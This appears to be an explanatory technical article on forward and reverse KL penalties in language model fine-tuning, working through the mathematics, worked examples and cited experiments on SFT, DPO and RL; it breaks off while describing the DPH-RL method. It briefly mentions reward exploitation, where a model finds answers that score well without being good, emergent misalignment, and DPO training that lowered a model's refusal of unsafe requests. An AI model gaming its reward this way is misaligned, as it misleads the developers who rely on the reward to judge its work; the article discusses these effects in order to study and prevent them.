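# Forward KL penalties in language model fine-tuning: how they keep likely tokens from being suppressed

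## What the penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

A forward KL penalty is an extra term in the loss function that developers minimise when they fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty compares the model in training with a frozen copy made before fine-tuning began. It stays small while the model still gives reasonable probability to whatever the frozen copy would be likely to produce, and it grows quickly when a word to which the frozen copy gives high probability becomes very unlikely. Developers add the penalty so that the model can learn a new task while the rest of its behaviour stays roughly the same.

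### Next-token probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Given a context, meaning the prompt and all the tokens so far, the network computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

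p(v | c) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u in the vocabulary

Here c is the context, v is a candidate token and z(v) is its logit. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

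Since the probabilities must add up to one, training cannot make one token more likely without making others less likely. Even training on a good answer takes probability away from every alternative at every position, including alternatives that were just as good. Here, suppression means a large drop in the probability of a token or answer that was likely under the starting model, such as from 0.4 to 0.01 or 0.00001. The probability never reaches exactly zero, because the softmax gives every token some probability.

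### Two ways to fine-tune

The base model, written p0, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before the current round of fine-tuning. It may be a raw pretrained model or one that has already had instruction training. Many authors call it the reference model. The fine-tuned model, written p, is the model whose weights are changing.

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's output in some ways. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives the right name and then continues with fragments of web text about governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through several further stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

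Those further stages use two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the tokens of given example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward and shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

SFT loss = − average of log p(y | x), over prompts x and example answers y

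RL loss = − average of A(x, y) · log p(y | x), over prompts x and answers y that the model itself samples

The factor A is the advantage, which is the reward of an answer relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. A poor answer usually has a negative advantage, so RL lowers its probability directly, whereas SFT lowers the probability of an answer only by raising that of others. Neither formula contains p0 or any text from outside the training task. The model's behavior on other prompts can therefore change without affecting the loss, and it often does, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

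### What can go wrong

Drift is any change in the model's behaviour that the fine-tuning was not meant to cause. Its best-documented form is forgetting, where the model loses skill at earlier tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. SFT improved performance on the new task but substantially lowered the benchmark scores; in mathematics, even a small gain came with a large loss. With RL, the benchmark scores barely changed. Across both SFT and RL runs, forgetting was correlated with the forward KL between the base model and the fine-tuned model on the new task. A quadratic function of this KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in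 the language models. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so these results are only indirect evidence of what a penalty would achieve.

Loss of variety is harder to see, because the usual scores can rise while it happens. Researchers often detect it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability s on each independent try, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose a base model solves one question half the time and another a tenth of the time. Its average pass@1 is 0.30, and its average pass@20 is about 0.94. If training lifts the first question to 0.9 and drops the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 0.45 but pass@20 falls to 0.50. Drawing more samples won't help, because the model can no longer solve the second question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example from 2025, in which Yue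 and colleagues found that RL improved results at small k while the base model still solved more problems at large k.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the training data, even if its benchmark scores and the variety of its outputs stay the same. The model might become curt, refuse harmless requests, or adopt attitudes that were only implicit in the training examples. The most serious case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples becomes broadly harmful. Skill benchmarks may miss such changes because the model can still do everything it could do before.

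### The penalty written out

For one context c, the two directions of KL divergence are

forward KL: KL(p0 || p) = Σ p0(v | c) · log [ p0(v | c) / p(v | c) ]

reverse KL: KL(p || p0) = Σ p(v | c) · log [ p(v | c) / p0(v | c) ]

with the sums running over all tokens v. Forward KL averages a log-ratio over what the base model would say. Reverse KL averages the opposite log-ratio over what the fine-tuned model would say. Both are zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. They are not, in general, equal. Take a context in which the base model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and suppose fine-tuning has moved them to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Forward KL is then −0.235 + 0.555 + 0, or about 0.32 nats. Reverse KL is 0.376 − 0.139 + 0, or about 0.24.

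The penalised loss adds the forward direction to whatever the developer was minimising already:

loss = task loss + λ × average over contexts c of KL(p0(· | c) || p(· | c))

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily each nat of divergence counts relative to the task loss. The contexts can come from the training examples or from different text, and the choice matters a lot. During training, both models process the same context and output their probabilities, but the gradient changes only the fine-tuned model's weights.

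The penalty is for making likely tokens less likely, not for their being likely. In the example, the second token contributes the only positive term, because its probability fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Had it stayed at 0.4, its term would have been 0.4 × log 1, which is zero. A token that stayed at 0.99 would also contribute zero. The first token's probability rose, so its term is negative, but this can't make the total penalty negative, because the added probability had to come from other tokens, whose terms always at least cancel the reduction. The logarithm determines how steeply the penalty rises as a likely token's probability approaches zero.

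### Why this amounts to distillation

Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL gives two sums:

KL(p0 || p) = − Σ p0(v | c) · log p(v | c) + Σ p0(v | c) · log p0(v | c)

The first sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy from p0 to p, which is the fine-tuned model's average log-loss on tokens sampled from the base model. The second is minus the entropy of p0, which measures how spread out the base model's predictions are. The base model is frozen, so for any fixed set of contexts its entropy is constant and has no gradient. Minimising forward KL is therefore the same training procedure as minimising the cross-entropy. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.263 nats and the entropy is 0.943, which gives the difference of 0.32 found above. The only practical difference is in how to read the logs, because the minimum KL is zero, while the minimum cross-entropy is the base model's entropy,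 which varies from text to text.

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the full output probabilities of another, the teacher. In a forward KL penalty, the teacher is the base model and the student is a copy of it that is learning something else at the same time. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of token v is p(v | c) − p0(v | c). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) derives this result in a slightly more general form. The penalty therefore pushes up the logit of any token whose probability is below its base probability and pushes down the logit of any token whose probability is above it.

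Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that the SFT loss is also a forward KL, plus a constant, with the training data in place of the teacher. When a developer computes the penalty on the same contexts as the SFT examples, the SFT loss and the penalty combine into a single cross-entropy towards a blended target, with weight 1 on the data and λ on the base model. Suppose the example answer contains the first of the three tokens. Plain SFT pulls the model towards probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. With λ = 1, the target becomes 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, so the second token keeps half of its original probability. On other text, there is no example token to blend with, so the penalty only holds the model to its old predictions.

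### Where the idea comes from

Hinton and colleagues wanted to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one. They argued that much of what a network has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, it is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. The large network made 67. A year later, in *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used the method to preserve what a network could already do. Before teaching an image classifier a new task, they recorded its old-task outputs on the new images. They then trained it on the new labels, with a weighted distillation loss to keep its old-task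 outputs close to the recorded ones, and so needed no data from the old tasks. They also found that other reasonable measures of similarity did nearly as well as the distillation loss, so the exact formula may not deserve much of the credit, at least in image classification.

The KL penalty familiar from RL has a separate origin and takes the divergence in the other direction. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017) trained networks to write melodies and molecular formulas. It rewarded the network for following rules, such as those of music theory, and subtracted KL(p || p0), where p0 is a fixed copy of the original network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to GPT-2, with rewards from a second model that imitated human judgments. The penalty was meant partly to keep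 the text coherent and on topic, and partly to stop the model from producing kinds of text for which the reward model's scores were meaningless, a problem that does not arise in distillation. According to Lambert, the reverse penalty is now being phased out of RL recipes for tool-using models, several of which have dropped it entirely.

### A warning about names

The term "forward KL" does not always refer to the same formula. Lambert uses it as above, for the direction that averages over the target's probabilities, while Mao and colleagues, in an appendix on reference policies, use "the forward KL" for KL(p || p0). Other authors don't name a direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has only "KL penalty" beside a formula for the reverse direction. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) introduces the term as a divergence "between" the policy in training and the initial one. Shenfeld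 and colleagues use nearly the same wording, "between the fine-tuned and base policy", for the opposite quantity, KL(p0 || p).

The reliable way to tell forward KL from reverse KL is to check which model's probabilities weight the average. In a formula, that model's probability appears outside the logarithm or under the expectation sign. If it is the base model, the penalty is forward KL, even if a paper calls it something else. In RL code, the fine-tuned model usually generates the tokens, and averaging log p − log p0 over them estimates reverse KL. In code that scores fixed text, the source of the contexts does not determine the direction, because the program can weight the log-ratios at each position by either model's probabilities.

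## Why lowering a likely token is expensive

Forward KL multiplies each token's log-ratio by that token's base probability, so halving a likely token's probability adds far more to the penalty than halving a rare token's. In the example used here, the base model gives four tokens in one context the probabilities A 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.09 and D 0.01. A and B could be two equally good ways to open an answer, C a less common one and D an odd one. Below, p_j is the fine-tuned model's probability of token j in this context, and p0_j is the base model's.

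### How supervised fine-tuning lowers the alternatives

At each position, SFT has one target, the next token in the example answer. Let q be the distribution of the training data in this context. If the context occurs only once, q is 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logit of token j is then p_j − q_j. This is negative for the target, so gradient descent raises its logit. For every other token the gradient is p_j, so gradient descent lowers the logits in proportion to the tokens' current probabilities, with the largest decreases for the most likely alternatives.

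Suppose the example answer continues with A. One gradient step directly on the logits, with a learning rate of 1, raises A's logit by 0.40 and lowers those of B, C and D by 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The new probabilities are 0.74, 0.18, 0.068 and 0.008, so B has lost 39 per cent of its probability, C 24 per cent and D 18 per cent. The data contained no evidence against B, which was only the most likely alternative to the word the annotator happened to write. The early steps can have a different effect when the target is a rare token. With D as the target, the same step lowers A to 0.50 but raises B to 0.34, because A's logit falls much further than B's. B falls later, as D's probability grows.

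Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a flow of logits from every other token to the target, which gains exactly what the others lose. They object that this lowers even sensible alternatives, so an example that reads "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely. They also object that the flow continues until the target has all the probability, because the loss keeps falling until then. Their method, GEM, in its simplest form takes logit only from the model's top choice and stops once the target has become the top choice. With repeated sampling from Llama-3.1-8B, GEM beat ordinary SFT by 5 points on chat and 8 points on code, and they report that it reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83 per cent. GEM does not use a KL penalty towards the base model, so these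 results support their account of the problem more than any particular solution.

In a real network, the logits do not move independently. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-likelihood of many answers, including some not in the training data. The training answers became more likely throughout. ChatGPT's rephrasings of them became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as training continued, even though they were good answers. Training on one answer also raises the likelihood of similar answers through the shared weights, but this effect fades as the loss shrinks.

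### Training on rejected answers

Some methods also train on bad answers. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt. Its loss falls as the following gap grows, where β is a positive constant:

β · log [ p(y⁺) / p0(y⁺) ] − β · log [ p(y⁻) / p0(y⁻) ]

The base model appears in this formula, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The loss can therefore improve while both answers become much less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

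The gradient on a rejected token is the SFT gradient with its sign reversed. If the rejected token r has weight w, a descent step lowers its logit in proportion to w(1 − p_r) and raises the logit of every other token j in proportion to w·p_j. The largest increase therefore goes to the most likely of the other tokens. Suppose D is the rejected token, with w and the learning rate both 1. After one step the probabilities are A 0.68, B 0.25, C 0.06 and D 0.002. D started at only 0.01, but B has dropped by 0.05 and C has lost about a third of its probability. After three steps A has 0.86, B 0.12 and C 0.02.

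Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that the most likely remaining token always gains probability, and found that the other tokens generally lose it, especially when the rejected token was unlikely to begin with. Their DPO runs fit this pattern. Almost every answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the preferred answers, while the log-likelihood of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-likelihood of the example answers more slowly, from −130 to −90. The squeezing weakened when they first ran SFT on the rejected answers to make them more likely before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69 per cent of comparisons with the usual procedure when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60 per cent when Claude was.

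RL pushes down answers with a negative advantage in a similar way. The model has just sampled those answers, so they are rarely very unlikely, and the squeezing should be milder. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a widely used RL method, and defines a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

Preference training sometimes makes even the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. In all their runs, on three models, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point in training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

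This can happen because the logits don't change independently. If they did, the two pushes at a single position would cancel for every other token, so "No" would rise and "Never" would fall. But a model computes each logit from a vector for the context and a vector for the token, and DPO moves the context vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Those vectors are similar, so the difference contains little of what they share, and a third token's vector can align with it better than the vector for "No" does.

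The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training only on pairs whose answers differed more clearly worked better still.

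It is less clear how much harm rejected answers cause. DPO multiplies its gradient by a factor that shrinks as the model learns to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one, which should limit the harm. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that take both images and text, found that this factor was often too weak when the rejected answer was already very unlikely. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of preferred and rejected answers in DPO and found that rejected answers limited the influence of preferred ones early in training. Later, they shaped behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, where they may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

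### What each change costs

The table gives the cost in nats of three changes to the example.

| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| B falls from 0.30 to 0.01 and A gains the difference | 0.784 | 0.317 |
| D rises from 0.01 to 0.30 and the rest shrink in proportion | 0.309 | 0.778 |
| D falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the rest grow in proportion | 0.036 | 0.009 |

In the first row, B's term in the forward KL is 0.30 × log 30, or 1.020. A's rise from 0.60 to 0.89 reduces the total by 0.237. In the reverse KL, B's term is 0.01 × log(1/30), which is slightly negative, so the whole penalty comes from A's rise. B has little weight there because the fine-tuned model almost never produces it.

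The second row shows nearly the opposite pattern. Forward KL gives little weight to the thirtyfold rise in D because D's base probability is only 0.01, so nearly all the penalty comes from the modest decreases in A, B and C. In the third row, D falls a hundredfold, which is a steeper fall than B's, but the forward KL penalty is about a twentieth as large.

The two directions differ most as B approaches zero. Every further tenfold fall in B adds about 0.69 nats (0.30 × log 10) to the forward KL, which grows without limit. The reverse KL levels off near 0.365, the contribution from having A at 0.90, so removing the last of B's probability adds almost nothing to it. The fall in "No" that Razin and colleagues saw, from 0.85 to 0.01, would give a forward KL of at least 3.5 nats at that one position.

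A measured forward KL therefore limits how far any token's probability can have fallen. If it is 0.05 nats in the example context, B's probability cannot be below about 0.17, no matter which tokens gained the probability it lost, while D's could be as low as 0.000025.

### The pull on a token that has already fallen

The cost of a change does not tell us how strongly training will reverse it. That depends on the gradient with respect to the token's logit. In forward KL, only log p depends on the logits. The derivative of log p_i with respect to the logit of token j is 1 − p_j when i and j are the same token, and −p_j otherwise. Averaging over the base model's probabilities and changing the sign gives the gradient already met in distillation:

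gradient of forward KL = p_j − p0_j

In reverse KL, the probabilities outside the logarithm depend on the logits too. The derivative of p_i is p_i times the same expression, and the product rule then gives

gradient of reverse KL = p_j × [ log(p_j / p0_j) − KL(p || p0) ]

*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas and points out the consequence. The reverse gradient has p_j as a factor, so it approaches zero as the token becomes rare, even though the logarithm that p_j multiplies grows in magnitude. The forward gradient approaches −p0_j instead. In the next table, B's probability falls and A's rises by the same amount. "Pull" is the size of the upward push on B's logit.

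| B's probability | Forward KL | Forward pull | Reverse KL | Reverse pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.290 | 0.317 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 1.469 | 0.299 | 0.358 | 0.006 |
| 0.0001 | 2.159 | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.0008 |

When B's probability is 0.0001, the forward pull on it is about 360 times the reverse pull. Forward KL can therefore bring back a token that training has already suppressed, whereas reverse KL does little for it directly. In the last row, the reverse gradient pushes C's logit up about 40 times as hard as B's, although C is exactly at its base value, because reverse KL falls fastest when probability moves from A to tokens that the model still uses. These formulas are for the full sums over the vocabulary. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that common estimates from sampled tokens can have different gradients.

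An experiment by Pang and colleagues gives some support for this difference. They trained models to stop revealing certain facts by distilling from a frozen teacher, a copy of the model prompted to refuse. Forward and reverse KL worked about equally well when the teacher gave a clear signal throughout the answer, but forward KL worked much better when the teacher's signal against the factual answer was mostly limited to the first few tokens. With this weaker teacher, the overlap between Llama2-7B's answers and the forbidden ones was 0.74 with reverse KL and 0.04 with forward KL; for Qwen3-8B it was 0.55 and 0.003. Pang and colleagues suggest that the gradients explain the gap. The models were learning responses to which they had previously assigned low probability. This is mathematically the same as restoring a suppressed token, although no one had suppressed these responses beforehand.

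The forward pull is also limited. The penalty grows without bound as a token's probability falls, but only logarithmically, so the slope never exceeds p0_j, or λ·p0_j with the penalty weight included. Plain SFT can't overcome this pull indefinitely, because its downward push on an alternative is p_j, which shrinks as the token becomes less likely. Training on rejected answers can, because its push on a rare rejected token stays close to w. If w is larger than λ·p0_j, the token keeps falling despite the penalty. With λ = 1, a steady push of 0.4 directly on B would be enough. DPO's push weakens as the model separates the chosen and rejected answers, so it can still balance with the forward pull.

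### Where the data and the penalty balance

For SFT the resting point has a simple formula. Suppose the developer computes the penalty on the same contexts as the training examples, and the model is flexible enough to produce any distribution in any context. At the minimum of the penalised loss the total gradient on every logit is zero:

(p_j − q_j) + λ(p_j − p0_j) = 0

and therefore

p = (q + λ·p0) / (1 + λ)

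This is the blended target from the discussion of distillation, rescaled to add up to one. Since q is never negative, every token keeps at least λ/(1 + λ) of its base probability, which is 50 per cent at λ = 1, about 9 per cent at λ = 0.1 and about 1 per cent at λ = 0.01. The forward KL at the optimum is therefore at most log(1 + 1/λ), which is 0.69 nats at λ = 1 and 2.40 at λ = 0.1.

With D as the target, the optimum in the example is as follows.

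| Token | Base model | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.045 |
| D (target) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.505 |

A, B and C keep their proportions to one another, so B is still half as likely as A. But the target's probability cannot rise above (1 + λ·p0) / (1 + λ), where p0 is its probability under the base model. At λ = 1 the model would produce D only about half the time, however long it trained. Above λ ≈ 1.7, A would still be the top choice, so a program that always picks the most likely token would never pick D, even though the model had learned to make D more likely.

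The ceilings multiply over a whole answer. If the base model gave every token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.01, then at λ = 0.1 the fine-tuned model would produce the exact answer about 15 per cent of the time. Most real answers contain many tokens that are already likely under the base model, and these have higher ceilings. However, the floor applies to bad alternatives as well as good ones. If A is a factual error that the developer wants to remove, λ = 1 preserves half of its probability.

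A reverse KL penalty on SFT also leaves each alternative with a fixed share of its base probability. Setting the total gradient to zero gives a share of exp(KL − 1/λ), where KL is the reverse divergence at the optimum. With D as the target, the alternatives keep 73 per cent of their base probability at λ = 1 but only 0.4 per cent at λ = 0.1. Forward KL's protection declines far more slowly as λ falls, though it is not stronger at every λ. The optimum takes another form when training uses a reward instead of example answers.

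*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) trains towards a similar blend, with weight α on an SFT distribution and 1 − α on the model's current distribution. It proves that the KL from the blend to the current model is at most α times the KL from the SFT distribution to the current model, which limits the size of each step. But the current model changes during training, so many small steps can still add up to a large departure from the base model. Using a frozen p0 in place of the current distribution would resist this departure.

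### What the penalty leaves cheap

Forward KL penalizes new behaviour only lightly, as the thirtyfold rise in D suggested. If a token was almost impossible under the base model, raising it to probability r and scaling down the other tokens in proportion gives a forward KL of about −log(1 − r), however small the token's base probability was. Suppose the base model produces an insult once in a million times in some context, and fine-tuning raises that to one time in twenty. The forward KL is 0.05 nats and the reverse KL is 0.49. A small forward KL therefore shows that the model still gives reasonable probability to most of what it used to produce, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has not started producing something else as well.

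The penalty for suppressing rare tokens is small, which can help. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of all the implausible tokens in a context at perhaps 3 per cent. Cutting that share a hundredfold adds only 0.11 nats to the forward KL, and it makes the model less likely to pick a nonsensical word that throws off the rest of the text. But a rare token can also be the start of an unusual solution to a hard problem, or the only correct continuation in a context that the base model had only partly learned to predict. The penalty depends only on how likely the token was, so it protects such a token no more than an equally rare typing error.

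### Why the floor is only approximate

The formula for the SFT optimum assumes that the model can set every probability in every context separately, but Aboulalaâ explains that it can't. The network summarises the context as a vector of roughly a thousand to ten thousand numbers, and each logit is the inner product of this vector with a vector for the token. There are usually more tokens than numbers in the context vector, so the network can't choose all the logits independently, and changing one token's logit tends to change the logits of tokens with similar vectors. This is why training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can also raise the probability of "Yes".

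Training on an example in one context also changes the model's predictions in others. Ren and Sutherland write this effect as a product of three factors, one of which measures how strongly a change in one context carries over to another. For example, a handwritten-digit classifier that trains on a 4 becomes more likely to mistake a 9 for a 4. In their language models, SFT on many questions made the answer to one question more likely as a reply to a different one. A likely token can therefore lose probability in a context that appears neither in the training examples nor in the text used to compute the penalty. The penalty's effect carries over to similar contexts in the same way, so it can protect some text outside the text used to compute it, though no formula here gives the amount.

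When different contexts require conflicting changes to the model, training reaches a compromise that lowers the average loss. Averaging weakens the protection of likely tokens in any single context. For example, if B's probability falls to 0.0001 in one context out of a thousand and the others don't change, the average forward KL is only about 0.002 nats.

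## Choosing between forward and reverse KL

A developer who adds a KL penalty is usually worried about one of two problems. Forward KL guards against the model losing good answers that the base model could give, such as a second way of solving a problem. Reverse KL guards against the model producing text that the base model would almost never write, because the penalty is large when the model often gives an answer to which the base model assigns very low probability. In RL, this second problem is often reward exploitation, where the model finds answers that score well without being good.

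### The best model for a given reward

Take one prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for a whole answer y. The aim is to find the probabilities p(y) that maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL penalty. Assume for now that the model can produce any probabilities that add up to one, with a Lagrange multiplier ν to enforce the sum. With reverse KL, the quantity to maximise is

Σ p(y)·r(y) − λ Σ p(y)·log [ p(y) / p0(y) ] − ν·[ Σ p(y) − 1 ]

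Setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives r(y) − λ·log [ p(y) / p0(y) ] − λ − ν = 0, and therefore

p(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Forward KL depends on p(y) only through −p0(y)·log p(y), so the condition becomes r(y) + λ·p0(y)/p(y) − ν = 0, and

p(y) = λ·p0(y) / (ν − r(y))

Here ν must exceed the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to one. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives the general relation between the reward and the optimal policy for a family of divergences that includes forward and reverse KL.

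Suppose the base model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and λ is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the odds in favour of the rewarded answer rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and the unrewarded answer keeps a probability of about 0.00005. Under forward KL, solving 0.05/(ν − 1) + 0.05/ν = 1 gives ν = 1.0525, so the unrewarded answer keeps a probability of 0.05/1.0525, or about 0.048. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in a hundred samples is 99 per cent with the forward penalty and less than 0.5 per cent with the reverse penalty. The next table shows the unrewarded answer's probability at other values of λ.

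| λ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.048 |
| 0.03 | 0.000000000000003 | 0.015 |

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, ν cannot exceed 1 + λ, so forward KL leaves every answer at least λ/(1 + λ) of its base probability. This is the same floor as in SFT. Under reverse KL, the floor is exp(−1/λ), which shrinks much faster as λ falls.

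Under both formulas, two answers with equal rewards keep the same proportions as in the base model, so reverse KL does not make a model settle on one of several correct answers. Many authors call reverse KL "mode-seeking", but that description fits a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks. When a language model with a reverse KL penalty loses some of its correct answers, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as random sampling, unfinished training or the limits of the network.

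Reverse KL, however, can do more than forward KL to hold down an answer that the base model almost never gives. Suppose the base model gives an answer one time in a million, and only that answer earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. At λ = 0.1, its probability rises to 0.022 under reverse KL and to 0.90 under forward KL. Under forward KL, it would still reach 0.90 if it had started a thousand times rarer. The reverse KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability, so a one-in-a-million answer needs a reward advantage of about 13.8 × λ to become as likely as all the others combined. At λ = 0.1 that is 1.38, more than any answer can earn. At λ = 0.05 it is only 0.69, and the answer's probability rises to 0.998. Reverse KL therefore protects against exploitation only while λ is large enough relative to the rewards.

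These formulas describe the result of perfect training. In practice, RL can reinforce an answer only after the model has sampled it, and a one-in-a-million answer may never be sampled.

### When an unrewarded answer is worth keeping

Keeping an unrewarded answer is useful when the reward is incomplete. An automatic checker may reject a correct answer because of its format, and a reward model may undervalue a style that some users prefer. An approach that fails on one problem may work on another, and suppressing it on the first can weaken it on the second because the model uses the same weights for both. If the developer plans another round of training with a different reward, that training can bring back the old answer only if the model still samples it occasionally.

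The probability that forward KL keeps on wrong answers is wasted when the checker is reliable and the user sees only one answer. In the two-answer example, the model with the forward penalty would answer wrongly 4.8 per cent of the time however long it trained. The error rate is higher on hard problems. If the base model is right only 10 per cent of the time, then at λ = 0.1 the optimum under forward KL is wrong 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent under reverse KL.

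A rare answer with a high reward may be an exploit, which the developer wants reverse KL to limit. It may also be a real solution that the base model seldom found, and then the same limit keeps the model from learning it. Neither formula distinguishes the two cases, because each uses only the reward and the base probability. A developer therefore has more reason to use reverse KL with a learned reward model, which the language model can fool. With an exact checker, rare answers are less dangerous, and losing good ones is the larger concern.

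### Reward and variety in preference training

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to DPO. Ordinary DPO comes from solving the reverse KL optimum for the reward. Solving the forward KL optimum instead gives r(y) = ν − β·p0(y)/p(y), with β as the penalty weight. The constant ν cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so the gap that training tries to widen becomes

β · p0(y⁻)/p(y⁻) − β · p0(y⁺)/p(y⁺)

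The forward KL version of DPO, part of a family called f-DPO, can reach the same reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers without suppressing the rejected answer nearly as much. If β is 0.1 and the preferred answer's probability does not change, ordinary DPO reaches a gap of 1 when the rejected answer has become about 22,000 times less likely, while the forward KL version reaches it when that answer is only 11 times less likely.

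The main experiment fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on human choices between assistant replies, then sampled 25 replies to each test prompt. In the results below, self-BLEU measures how much the replies overlap, so lower is more varied, and distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are distinct. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergence lie between forward and reverse KL.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
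|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied replies, but its accuracy was poor. If accuracy means picking the preferred reply in a pair, guessing would score 50 per cent. The result may reflect the strength of the constraint as much as its direction, because forward KL is much tighter at the same β. The probability of a 100-token reply falls elevenfold if the probability of each token falls by an average of only 2 per cent, so the gradient of the loss may have become negligible before the model had learned much. Comparing the two directions at equal accuracy would be more informative.

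In a smaller experiment that trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, forward KL again gave the highest entropy and reverse KL the lowest. Wang and colleagues also tried the penalties with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Subtracting forward KL from the reward made training unstable, because its values varied much more than those of reverse KL. Training worked better when the penalty was a separate term in the loss.

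### Pass@1 and pass@k in reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence from RL comes from *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In its method, DPH-RL, the base model answers every training problem eight times before training. Problems that it solves at least six times (for Llama) or seven times (for Qwen) form a mastered set. On all other problems, the model trains on the reward with no KL term. On the mastered problems, the only loss is a divergence from the base model, computed on a correct answer saved from the base model. With forward KL, training on the mastered problems amounts to SFT on the base model's correct answers.

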